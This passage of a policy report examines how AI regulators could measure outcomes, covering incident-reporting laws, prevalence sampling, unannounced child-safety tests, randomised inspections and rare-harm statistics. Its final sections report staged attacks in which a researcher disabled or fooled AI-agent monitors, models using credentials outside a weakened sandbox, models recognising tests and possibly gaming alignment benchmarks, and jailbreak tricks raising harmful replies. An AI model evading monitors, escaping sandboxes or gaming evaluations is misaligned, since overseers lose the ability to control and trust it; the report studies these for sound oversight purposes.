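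The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also relies on reports of individual incidents. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, to report a "serious incident" to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must then investigate the cause. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separately had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Most rules on high-risk systems were due to start in August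 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone them.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider has to judge whether its system probably caused the harm, so the number of reports will depend partly on how readily companies accept that it did. The article doesn't require authorities to publish a total.

| Reporting duty | What the authority receives | What the public sees | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
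| SB 243, California | Yearly number of crisis referrals and a description of protocols | The same data, on a state website | Tally |
| SB 53, California | A description of each critical safety incident | A yearly summary without names | Case files for the state, a tally for the public |
| AI Act, EU | A report on each serious incident | No total required under Article 73 | Case files |

None of the three laws asks for a rate, such as referrals per thousand users.

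### What a single case can teach

Compulsory reports can be useful even if their total is meaningless, because one well-described case can expose a fault that a total would hide. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user, a human reviewer examined the account, and the company banned it. OpenAI decided not to tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent plan for violence. The user later carried out an attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

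A ban count would include that decision as one successful enforcement action. But in a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), described two failures in the case. OpenAI's threshold for referral had been too strict, and the company would have referred the account under its revised criteria. Its system for catching repeat offenders had also missed the attacker's second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI promised to improve that system and to set up a direct contact with the Canadian police.

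OpenAI wrote the letter after Canadian ministers called it to a meeting about an attack that was already national news. Without a duty to report, the public may learn such lessons only from cases that journalists or ministers notice. A single case can also mislead, because it shows that the old threshold missed one dangerous person but not how many harmless people would be reported to the police under a lower one.

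A duty to report can go wrong when the law punishes only missing reports, because companies then have a reason to send too many. Amazon set its scanner to be over-inclusive so that it would not miss anything, and it sent NCMEC about 250 false items for every confirmed one. The head of the CyberTipline complained that the reports contained "very little to almost no information", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

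A report's value depends largely on its details. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says that staff identified more than 53,000 reports in 2025 that were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger, and passed them to the police. But more than 10% of the reports from companies did not contain enough information to show where the offence took place. NCMEC named 12 companies with especially poor reports, including Amazon AI Services, the chatbot maker Character Technologies and X.AI. It said that Amazon AI Services, X.AI and the dating app Grindr had improved significantly by early 2026. Being named may have helped, as it did with the workplaces that OSHA publicised, but NCMEC also contacts companies privately about poor reports.

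Other companies can learn from a case only if they can read about it. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, which describes the origins of a separate public collection of AI failures, starts with American aviation because US law requires that industry to report incidents. Aviation investigators also publish detailed accounts of what went wrong, so one airline can correct a fault that another discovered. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services similar information, but a developer reading a report of only anonymous totals could not learn which safeguard had failed at another company.

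## Which outcome measures could AI regulators require instead?

To learn whether people are safer, a regulator has to measure the harms they encounter or suffer. Six measures could do this for common harms such as sexual content shown to minors, impersonation, fraud and bad advice to people in crisis. Each is a rate or a distribution, so it doesn't rise merely because enforcers work harder.

| Measure | Formula | Who should collect it | Where it helps most |
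|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Violating conversations (or views) in a random sample ÷ all those sampled | The company draws the sample, outside reviewers mark it | Sexual content, crisis advice |
| Compliance rate | Unannounced tests passed ÷ tests run | The regulator, or testers it hires | Crisis advice, age checks |
| Return rate | Removed products back within 90 days with the same fault ÷ products removed | The regulator, from its own list | Impersonation bots, cloning tools |
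| Views before removal | Views of each violating item up to its removal, as a total and a median | The platform, with outside checks | Fake videos, impersonation |
| Survey rate | People who report the harm ÷ people surveyed | The regulator or a statistics office | Fraud, sexual deepfakes |
| Wrongful-removal rate | Legitimate items in a random sample of removals ÷ removals sampled | Independent reviewers | A check on over-removal |

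### Prevalence in random samples

To estimate prevalence, a company draws conversations at random from everything that took place in, say, a month, and trained reviewers mark each one. A standard formula gives the number they need to read:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Here p is the expected prevalence, e is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Suppose that about 0.1% of a chatbot's conversations with minors contain sexual content, and the regulator wants to estimate that share to within 0.02 percentage points. Then n is 3.84 × 0.001 × 0.999 ÷ 0.0002², or about 96,000 conversations. If each takes two minutes to read, the review takes 3,200 hours, roughly a year's work for two people. A large AI company could easily afford that, but a start-up with ten employees could not.

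Halving the margin of error requires four times the sample. Rarer harms also need larger samples. At a prevalence of 0.01%, the same relative precision takes 960,000 conversations. Even two yearly samples of 96,000 would not reliably show a fall from 0.1% to 0.08%, because the margin of error on the difference is about 0.027 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.02-point fall.

Software can reduce the amount of reading. Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling for estimating detection rates, and it also works for estimating prevalence. A classifier sorts the conversations into a suspicious group and the rest, and reviewers read a random sample from each. If the classifier flags 1% of conversations and that 1% contains nine-tenths of the violations, reviewers could reach the same margin of error with about 16,000 conversations, some 3,500 of them flagged. A poor classifier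 would widen the margin without biasing the estimate, because reviewers still read some of the conversations it didn't flag. In this example, however, they would expect to find only about one violation among the 12,000 unflagged conversations, so a cautious regulator would have them read more.

Outsiders can estimate how common violations are when the material is public. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, trained classifiers to flag nearly every comment that might break any of eight widely shared norms in 97 popular Reddit communities, then paid people to check a sample of the flagged comments. They estimated that 4.28% of the comments still visible in late 2020 broke a norm (95% confidence interval 2.50% to 6.26%). Moderators had removed only about one violating comment in ten. The estimate for 2016 was 6.25%,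 but the confidence intervals for the two years overlap, so chance could explain the apparent improvement.

Chatbot conversations are private, so only the developer can sample them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Another 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the groups overlap. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the Youth AI Safety Institute at the American advocacy group Common Sense Media, reports that OpenAI claimed over a billion weekly users by September 2026. If the rate has not changed, about 1.5 million people a week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

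These estimates measure users' distress, most of which ChatGPT presumably didn't cause. To work out how common bad crisis advice is, regulators would also need to know how often the chatbot responds badly. OpenAI reported that an update had cut unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65% in real use, but it did not give the rate before or after. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI did publish both rates for a set of test conversations, in which compliance with its own standards rose from 77% to 91%. However, it chose these conversations to be difficult and warned that they don't represent ordinary use.

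A regulator could ask for both the share of conversations that involve a crisis and the share of those that the chatbot handles badly. If 0.1% of conversations involve a crisis and the chatbot handles 5% of those badly, the prevalence of bad crisis advice is 0.005%. Measuring the 5% to within two percentage points takes only about 460 crisis conversations, provided reviewers can find them. That condition matters because the chatbot probably does worst when it fails to notice a person's distress, and a classifier used to find crisis conversations may miss the same ones.

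OpenAI acknowledges that software sensitive enough to catch a useful share of rare cases will also flag many harmless ones. The same is true of human reviewers. If they catch every violation but wrongly mark one harmless conversation in 1,000, they will report a prevalence of about 0.2% when the true figure is 0.1%, and a larger sample won't correct the error. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. A regulator would therefore want two reviewers for every conversation marked as a violation, with a third to settle disagreements, which adds little work when violations are rare.

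A company can lower its reported prevalence by narrowing the definition of a violation or by enlarging the denominator, for example by counting millions of short automated exchanges as conversations. The share of views that break a policy can also be much smaller than the share of people affected. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Facebook's report that 0.08% of content views broke its bullying and harassment policy with a survey in which 11% of users aged 13 to 15 had been bullied within a week. Some of that gap comes from the company's definition of bullying, but the two numbers need not conflict. A teenager who views 200 posts a day sees 1,400 a week, and at 0.08% would see about one violation.

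Regulators should therefore set the definition and the denominator before taking the first sample. Definitions will still have to change, and OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with its past ones. When a definition changes, reviewers can label the same sample under both the old and new versions to measure how much of the change in prevalence came from the new definition.

### Unannounced tests

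To measure a compliance rate, testers open ordinary accounts, pose as the people a rule is meant to protect, and mark each response against a written standard. The regulator needs no company data. The sample can also be far smaller than for prevalence, because testers create the risky situation instead of waiting for one to occur. In the worst case, a compliance rate near 50%, a margin of five points at 95% confidence takes 3.84 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05², or about 385 tests. A rate near 90% takes only about 139. Sampling products from a short register reduces the worst-case number, to 183 for the 346 generative AI services that had registered in China by March 2025.

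However, the 385 tests give only one rate. A regulator that wants a separate rate for each of 11 apps and four harms needs almost 17,000 tests. *We evaluated the AI apps kids use*, by the child-safety testing project KORA, reports that 47% of 1,144 simulated conversations with 11 apps failed. KORA ran four conversations per app for each of 26 risks, or 104 per app. That is enough to estimate one app's overall failure rate to within about ten points, but four conversations show very little about how an app handles a particular risk. KORA kept the cost down by having one AI system play the child and another judge the replies. A regulator could do the same if people re-marked a random sample of the judgements.

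Conversations with an app can reveal faults that its paperwork doesn't show. KORA found that the apps' filters, policies and parental controls looked mediocre but not alarming, while their conversations showed deeper risks. Most apps coped with explicit topics such as sexual abuse but did worse with grooming, manipulation and children who grew too attached.

The most detailed test of crisis advice to minors concerns ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that OpenAI introduced in August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts that summer before the launch and repeated the same prompts afterwards, using more than 4,000 in all. Clinicians identified the prompts that called for crisis support. The share of replies to these prompts that mentioned a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it, according to Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode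 isn't safe*. The share that referred teenagers to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%, though ChatGPT more often told them to talk to a trusted adult.

The testers could calculate these rates because they knew how many prompts warranted a referral, which California's yearly count of crisis referrals doesn't show. The results still depend on what counts as a pass. The Institute also reports that ChatGPT missed just over one in four warranted referrals, a much better result than the 23% referral rate for hotlines, presumably because this measure also counted other kinds of referral.

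OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, in which case the Institute's before-and-after comparison measured the combined effect of that change and the new protections. Repeating the prompts on adult accounts, which did not get the protections, would have helped to separate the two effects.

OpenAI disputed the findings, as Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports. Part of the dispute concerned alerts to parents, which testers did not trigger when they discussed suicide or self-harm on newly linked accounts, even after an hour. OpenAI then disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working after accounts are linked, though Fowler writes that some failures came well after that. Alerts did arrive on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. Test accounts are usually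 newer than real users' accounts, so testers need to keep a stock of accounts with a realistic history, which makes testing slower and more expensive. The Institute also takes money from AI companies, including makers of products it evaluates, though it says it keeps full editorial control.

Protections for minors work only if the product recognises that a user is a minor. For a week, the Institute's testers used accounts registered to adults and sent about 1,000 prompts that mentioned topics such as puberty and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never switched them to teen mode, even when they wrote that they were 13. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), an audit of several chatbots, found that the chatbots could estimate a user's age but did nothing when they identified a child. A compliance rate measured only on accounts with a correct birth date would therefore overstate protection.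 For example, if a chatbot recognises 40% of children and protects 90% of those, only 36% of children are protected.

The result also depends on how hard testers try to get harmful responses. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes tests in which 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children were harmful, rising to 82% when testers used simple tricks to get past its refusals. The campaign group that ran the tests, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, had found 53% of 1,200 responses harmful a year earlier in *Fake friend* (2025), but it had sent those prompts through OpenAI's interface for developers, so the fall from 53% to 41% doesn't establish that ChatGPT improved. A regulator could avoid this problem by repeating one fixed set of prompts in every round and adding a new set that companies haven't seen.

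Averages across products can also mislead. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that ten chatbots gave usable help about 75% of the time in tests by researchers posing as 13-year-old boys. Only Anthropic's Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers. The average doesn't reflect how many people use each chatbot. If nine of ten products pass a test but the one that fails has 60% of the users, the compliance rate is 90% even though most users have an unsafe product. Regulators should report the rate both per product and weighted by users.

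Small tests can still answer some questions. In September 2025, researchers posing as a 13-year-old in Dublin used OpenAI's European reporting form to report 20 harmful responses. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the company answered one within two weeks. If the reports were independent, a result that low would make a true response rate above 25% unlikely. They weren't, because they all came from one account in one day, but a company that promised to answer most reports would still need to explain the result.

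Unannounced testing guards against companies behaving better only while they are being watched. *Under the Spotlight* (Wei, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used daily satellite data to show that particle pollution around Chinese factories dropped when investors were due to visit. Testers should also vary their network addresses and prompts so that companies can't recognise them, and they need to be independent of the companies they test. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that after China's central government gave pollution stations to outside firms, local governments bought more from the firm assigned to them, and reported pollution then fell. Rivals could also do the testing. Meta's contractors reportedly used fake teenage accounts to try risky prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI (Ticong, 2026, *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*). A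 competitor has the skill and the motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them.

### Before and after a removal

Regulators who go on removing products and posts can learn much more from each removal than that it happened.

Views before removal measure how late the removal came. Platforms already log views, so reporting them takes almost no extra work, and an auditor could check the figure by posting harmless items and comparing the platform's count with a known number of visits. For a bot, the equivalent is the number of people who talked to it. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 fake videos, 950 with 10 views each and 50 with 100,000 each. The median is 10 views, the mean is about 5,000, and the total is about 5 million. A company that reported only the median would look very fast. Deleting thousands of unseen items would lower the median and the mean but not the total, so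 the total is the hardest to game. The total still leaves out views of videos the platform never found and of any copies shared in private groups, where nobody counts views. For fraud, money lost matters more than views, since a single call with a cloned voice can empty an account.

The return rate measures whether removals last. The regulator draws a random sample from the products removed in a given month, and an inspector searches for each one 90 days after its removal. Suppose a regulator has removed 14,000 bots and inspectors check 385 of them. If 154 are back with the same fault, the return rate is 40%, give or take five points, and about 8,400 of the 14,000 removals have lasted. A product that comes back with the fault corrected should count as a success.

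A returned bot is hard to recognise if its name and picture have changed. Inspectors can compare its opening message, style and answers to a few standard prompts, while the platform can compare the creator's account and the hidden instructions. If inspectors spot only 80% of the returned bots, a measured return rate of 40% means a true rate of 50%. Companies could lower their measured rate by defining "the same product" narrowly, and a creator who learns of the deadline could wait until day 91. A second check at nine months would catch some of these late returns, as well as slow relapses like those of the Chinese power plants.

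The wrongful-removal rate is the share of removals that should not have happened. Independent reviewers judge a random sample of removed items without knowing what the platform decided. If the true rate is about 9%, as Meta's own estimate for Facebook implies, reviewers need about 790 items to measure it to within two percentage points. Platforms would have to keep copies of what they delete, including harmful and private material, under strict protection.

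A vague rule makes the wrongful-removal rate easy to game, because few removals are wrong under a rule against "undesirable" information. Reviewers should therefore judge each item twice, against the platform's rules and against the law. Wei and colleagues advise regulators to examine precision and recall separately, since a single score that combines them hides whether a platform removes too much or too little. A platform can easily achieve a low wrongful-removal rate by removing almost nothing, so the rate means little without prevalence or a detection rate.

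### Surveys of users and victims

Some harms don't appear in a company's records. A chatbot developer can't tell whether a user followed the chatbot's advice, and the owner of a voice-cloning tool may never learn that a customer used it for fraud. Surveys can find these cases, as national crime surveys find unreported crimes.

Companies have run such surveys themselves. Lubin and colleagues describe an Instagram survey that became public through a lawsuit. Instagram asked a random sample of users about the previous seven days. Among users aged 13 to 15, 19% had received unwanted sexually explicit content, 13% had received an unwanted sexual advance, and 8% had seen content that encouraged or depicted self-harm. An outside body could have asked the same questions, and a sample of about 940 teenagers would be enough to measure a rate of 11% to within two percentage points.

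Surveys can also show who caused the harm. A July 2026 survey of teenagers by Common Sense Media found that sexual deepfakes often involve friends, former partners and classmates. A tally of deleted apps could not have produced this finding, which suggests a role for schools as well as app stores in reducing the harm.

Measuring rare harms requires large surveys. If 0.5% of adults lose money to a cloned voice in a year, a survey of 10,000 adults will find about 50 victims and put the rate between 0.36% and 0.64%. Some victims won't know that the voice was artificial, so the survey should ask about the call first and the technology afterwards. Memory and embarrassment also distort answers, and people have different ideas of what counts as a bad experience. In one leaked Facebook study that Lubin and colleagues cite, more than 70% of users had seen content they wanted to see less of, and much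 of that content probably broke no rule.

Companies can't easily game a survey that someone else runs, but a regulator might soften the questions to make its own work look better. Keeping the questions fixed prevents that and makes results comparable from year to year. The University of Southern California's Neely Center asks respondents which platform an experience happened on, and its results agree with other evidence about which platforms are worst. Asking about named chatbots in the same way would let a regulator compare products without access to any of them. The Australian survey of children showed that such answers can also help readers interpret a removal total.

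### Estimating what two searches both missed

To estimate prevalence, regulators need a complete list to sample from, and often there isn't one. For example, nobody has a register of all the bots that impersonate real people across dozens of platforms and messaging apps. Ecologists have the same problem counting fish in a lake, and they solve it by sampling twice and using the overlap to estimate the total.

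Suppose one team searches for violating bots and finds 1,000. A second team, working separately, finds 600, of which 150 were also on the first team's list. The second team therefore found 15% of the bots that the first team had identified. If it found the same share of all violating bots, its 600 are 15% of the total, which is 4,000:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 1,000 × 600 ÷ 150 = 4,000

Together the two teams found 1,450 different bots, so both missed about 2,550. Allowing for random variation, the total is between roughly 3,500 and 4,500. The method also estimates each team's detection rate, 25% for the first and 15% for the second. If a platform's own moderation served as the first team, the regulator could estimate the platform's detection rate, which it can't do from a removal count alone.

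The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a bot more or less likely to be on the other. If both teams search for the same keywords, the overlap will be too large and the total too low. With an overlap of 300, the estimate would be only 2,000. If one team searches in English and the other in Spanish, the overlap will be too small and the total too high.

Even if the teams work independently, their estimate can be wrong when some bots are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 4,000 violating bots, 1,000 popular and 3,000 obscure, and each team finds 60% of the popular ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each team finds 900 bots, and they have 390 in common, which gives an estimate of about 2,080, just over half the true number. Estimating popular and obscure bots separately would solve this problem. In practice, the errors are mostly underestimates, because bots that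 are easy for one team to find are usually easy for another, so the result is best treated as a rough minimum.

The teams should use methods that are as different as possible, such as keyword searches for one and user complaints for the other. They should also search in the same week, before bots disappear or new ones arrive, and agree beforehand on what counts as a violation. The main drawback is that the second search will mostly seem to duplicate the first. A platform could inflate its estimated detection rate by passing its own list to the second team, since that would increase the overlap.

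### Did enforcement cause the change?

Even a real fall in prevalence may have nothing to do with the regulator. Finding out requires comparing products that the regulator treated differently, and the treatments should be assigned at random.

Workplace safety inspections show why. Inspectors often visit a workplace because of a recent injury, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others, which makes inspections look harmful. Injuries also tend to drop after an unusually bad year whether or not anyone visits, which makes inspections look more effective than they are. Statistical adjustment may not remove these distortions. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), a proposal for a low-cost randomised trial, warns that ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate.

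From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency happened to avoid this problem by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no sign that inspections reduced jobs, sales or firms' chances of survival.

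The choice of data mattered as much as the lottery. Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee why the researchers had not used the injury logs that employers must keep. Inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order employers to improve them, so an inspection can raise recorded injuries while making the workplace safer. After OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled. The researchers instead used workers' compensation claims, because inspections give employers no new reason to change how they record them. An AI regulator that judged its inspections by the incidents companies report would have the same problem, and could avoid it by using unannounced tests or surveys.

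Levine found evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years, much longer than the air stayed cleaner around Chinese power plants. Workplace hazards may be easier to fix permanently, or Californian employers may have expected further visits. The study covers only single-site firms with at least ten employees in one state. It also can't measure how much the threat of inspection improved uninspected workplaces. If they improved too, the programme's true benefit is larger than 9.4%.

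Levine's warning about voluntary schemes also applies to AI. OSHA reported that firms in its voluntary programme had far fewer injuries than their industries' averages, but a firm needed a below-average injury rate to join and to stay. Similarly, if an AI regulator certified only chatbots that passed a safety test, a report that certified chatbots were safer would reflect the regulator's own admission rule.

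A Chinese trial tested what information inspectors need. Large polluters in China have monitors that record emissions every hour, but inspectors visiting a province had relied mainly on complaints from residents, some of which were false reports by rival firms, according to J-PAL's *Improved Environmental Inspections in China and Their Effects*. Douglas Almond and Shuang Zhang used the hourly data to identify firms that exceeded their limits or reported suspicious patterns, such as repeated identical readings. J-PAL's *Environmental inspections for pollution regulation enforcement in China* reports that they divided 297 firms at random and gave inspectors the data for only one group.

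J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, lists the results as forthcoming, so the trial doesn't yet show whether the data helped. Its design is still useful because the researchers measure both whether firms were more likely to be inspected and whether emissions, local air and people's health changed. If emissions don't fall, they can tell whether the data failed to prompt more inspections or the inspections failed to cut emissions.

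One Chinese experiment shows how to look for displacement. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned polluting firms to receive public complaints on social media, private complaints, or neither. Public complaints to the regulator substantially reduced violations and pollution. The experiment also varied the share of firms targeted in each prefecture. Pollution did not rise among the other firms where that share was high, as it would have if it had simply moved to them.

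An earlier version of the study, *Citizen Participation and Government Accountability*, reported that violations fell by 60%, but air emissions by only 12.4% and water emissions by only 3.8%. A firm that goes from slightly over the limit to slightly under it eliminates a violation but hardly reduces its pollution. Even a well-run experiment can make enforcement look more effective than it is if it counts only breaches of a threshold.

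A regulator could inspect a random half of registered AI services and, some months later, send unannounced testers to every registered service. If inspection cuts the share that fail from 20% to 10%, a study with about 200 services in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That is feasible for a national register but not for large platforms, since Shanghai's campaign involved only 17. For platforms, the random, staggered start suggested earlier for the CAC's campaigns would work better. Suppose failures fall from 20% to 8% at the inspected platforms, and from 20% to 15% at those still waiting. The estimated effect is 12 − 5 = 7 points, and an agency that reported 12 would be crediting its inspections with improvement that also occurred without them. The lottery should select platforms rather than individual bots, because an inspection that changes a platform's moderation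 affects every bot on it. With only 17 platforms, however, the comparison would detect only large effects.

Delaying inspections for a study is easier to defend when the agency couldn't have inspected everyone at once. The study's rules need an exception for urgent cases, because it would be wrong to leave a chatbot alone after testers had found it encouraging children to harm themselves.

Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science studied two chatbot bills. Its *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) lists policy options that legislators could enact, including mandatory transparency to build an evidence base and a review of each law's impact once it is in force. A review can show much more if the state collects data on chatbots before the law takes effect, as Australia's regulator did by surveying children.

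### Privacy, cost and dependence on companies

The measures that reveal most about exposure also intrude most on users' privacy. Of the 96,000 conversations in the prevalence example, about 95,900 would break no rule, and many would concern illness, money or relationships. To limit the intrusion, reviewers could work inside the company on text with names removed, and software could do the first reading, but people could still be recognised from what they say about their lives. Asking users to donate their conversations solves the problem of consent, but people with something to hide will decline, so the sample won't be representative.

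Test accounts don't involve real users' conversations, but they can't show how often real people encounter the danger. Lubin and colleagues note that test accounts usually violate a platform's terms of service, so a regulator that relies on outside testers should give those testers legal protection. Surveys intrude only on people who agree to answer, but questions about suicide or abuse require trained interviewers and somewhere to refer a child who discloses suicidal thoughts or abuse.

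Measuring outcomes in real use requires the companies' own data. KORA's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* asks developers to share anonymised usage data, because only they can see what children ask and when distress appears. Lubin and colleagues propose that courts require access to company data in judgments or settlements, as courts have done with the makers of other harmful products. This access would include the randomised tests that platforms regularly run on their own features and outsiders seldom see.

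Regulators can check some of what companies tell them. Suppose testers hold 400 crisis conversations from ordinary accounts and then ask the developer which accounts its system flagged that month. If the list includes 240 of the 400, the system detects about 60% of such conversations. Testers may express distress more plainly than real users do, so the rate for real users is probably lower. The company can't prepare for the check unless it knows which accounts belong to testers, and the regulator doesn't have to read real users' messages.

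## How can compliance be measured when the harm is rare or has not happened?

Prevalence samples and victim surveys work for fraud or bad crisis advice because those harms happen often enough to count. They can't work for the worst harms people fear from AI, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid. Where nobody has suffered such a harm, the outcome measure is zero whether the country has excellent safeguards or has just been lucky.

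### What a clean record shows

Suppose a tester tries *n* times to get a model to help with a weapon and never succeeds. If the model's true failure rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of that clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record one time in 20 solves this equation:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 attempts with no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the model fails less than about 1% of the time. An attacker who keeps trying could still succeed against a model with a failure rate just below that limit.

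| Clean attempts | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The rule also assumes that the tester's attempts resemble a real attacker's. Three hundred prompts from one team using one method are closer to a single trial than to three hundred independent ones. Attackers also share whatever works, so one weakness can lead to thousands of failures.

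The historical record is even weaker evidence. If ten AI companies operate for three years without a catastrophe, the chance of one could still be about 10% per company per year, because the record covers only 30 company-years. Showing that the chance was below 0.1% would take the ten companies 300 years without a catastrophe. They replace their models every few months, so most of that record would concern models no longer in use.

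A disaster would come too late to serve as a measure, and a single one would not be enough to estimate the rate precisely. One event in 30 company-years is consistent with an annual rate per company of anywhere from about 0.1% to 19%. Disasters usually require several failures, each more common than the disaster itself, so regulators can measure how often safeguards fail, how often models misbehave in tests and how often something nearly goes wrong.

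### Staged attacks on safeguards

Airport security has the same problem, because attacks on aircraft are too rare for their number to show whether screening works. The US Transportation Security Administration publishes a tally of the guns its screeners find, which passed 2,200 in 2014. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried fake explosives or banned weapons past the screeners in 67 of 70 tests. Even allowing for chance, the screeners probably caught no more than 12% of what these testers carried. The investigators knew the system's weak points, so screeners presumably did better against travellers who had forgotten there was a pistol in their hand luggage.

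METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has staged similar attacks inside AI companies. It targeted the systems that watch the companies' own AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) for severe misbehaviour. According to METR's list of publications, a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that the researcher, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort.

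The same test also gave some reassurance, because monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thinks that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat. This presumably holds only while models plan in a form that a monitor can read, so someone would have to repeat the test as models change. In October 2026, METR reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, run with the AI safety research group Redwood Research, also found new vulnerabilities.

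The number of vulnerabilities found is also a tally, and a tester with more time will find more. The share of staged attacks that the monitors catch and the expert time needed to get past them would be easier to compare from year to year. If equally skilled testers needed three days to beat a company's monitors last year and three weeks this year, the monitors have probably improved.

### Rates of unsafe behaviour in controlled tests

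Testers can also make a rare behaviour common enough to measure by creating the conditions for it. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%.

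The drop from 39% is far too large to be due to chance, and a few dozen scenarios per model would have been enough to detect it. The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% means very little, because reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 120,000 scenarios per model.

These rates are harder to interpret when models suspect a test, as a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 did in 96% of cases in a UK government evaluation. Training can also distort them. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on various alignment benchmarks (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. A regulator could reduce that problem by keeping some scenarios secret from the developer.

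The 3.1% figure is most useful for comparing models given the same test. Even if it is accurate, it is not the chance of an escape in ordinary use, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to make escape possible.

Some evidence suggests that tests of this kind anticipate real behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes two 2026 incidents with the company's models to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in the documents it publishes with its models. The tests had therefore identified the right weaknesses, but Anthropic evidently had not corrected them in time.

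### Learning from near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA jet descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created a confidential reporting system for near misses, events that could have become disasters. NASA has run it since 1976, so pilots don't have to report to the agency that can punish them. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. NASA warns that the number of reports doesn't show how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary. Safety staff use the reports mainly to find hazards.

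The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates how close events at nuclear plants came to disaster. Its analysts start from what failed and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too, damaging the reactor's core. They call an event a precursor if that probability was at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it was at least one in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The Commission put the probability of core damage at about six in 1,000.

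Weighting events this way avoids one of the main faults of enforcement tallies, which count a trivial bot and a dangerous one equally. AI regulators can't copy the method yet because nobody has records for the safeguards around AI agents comparable to the decades of records nuclear analysts have on how often pumps and valves fail.

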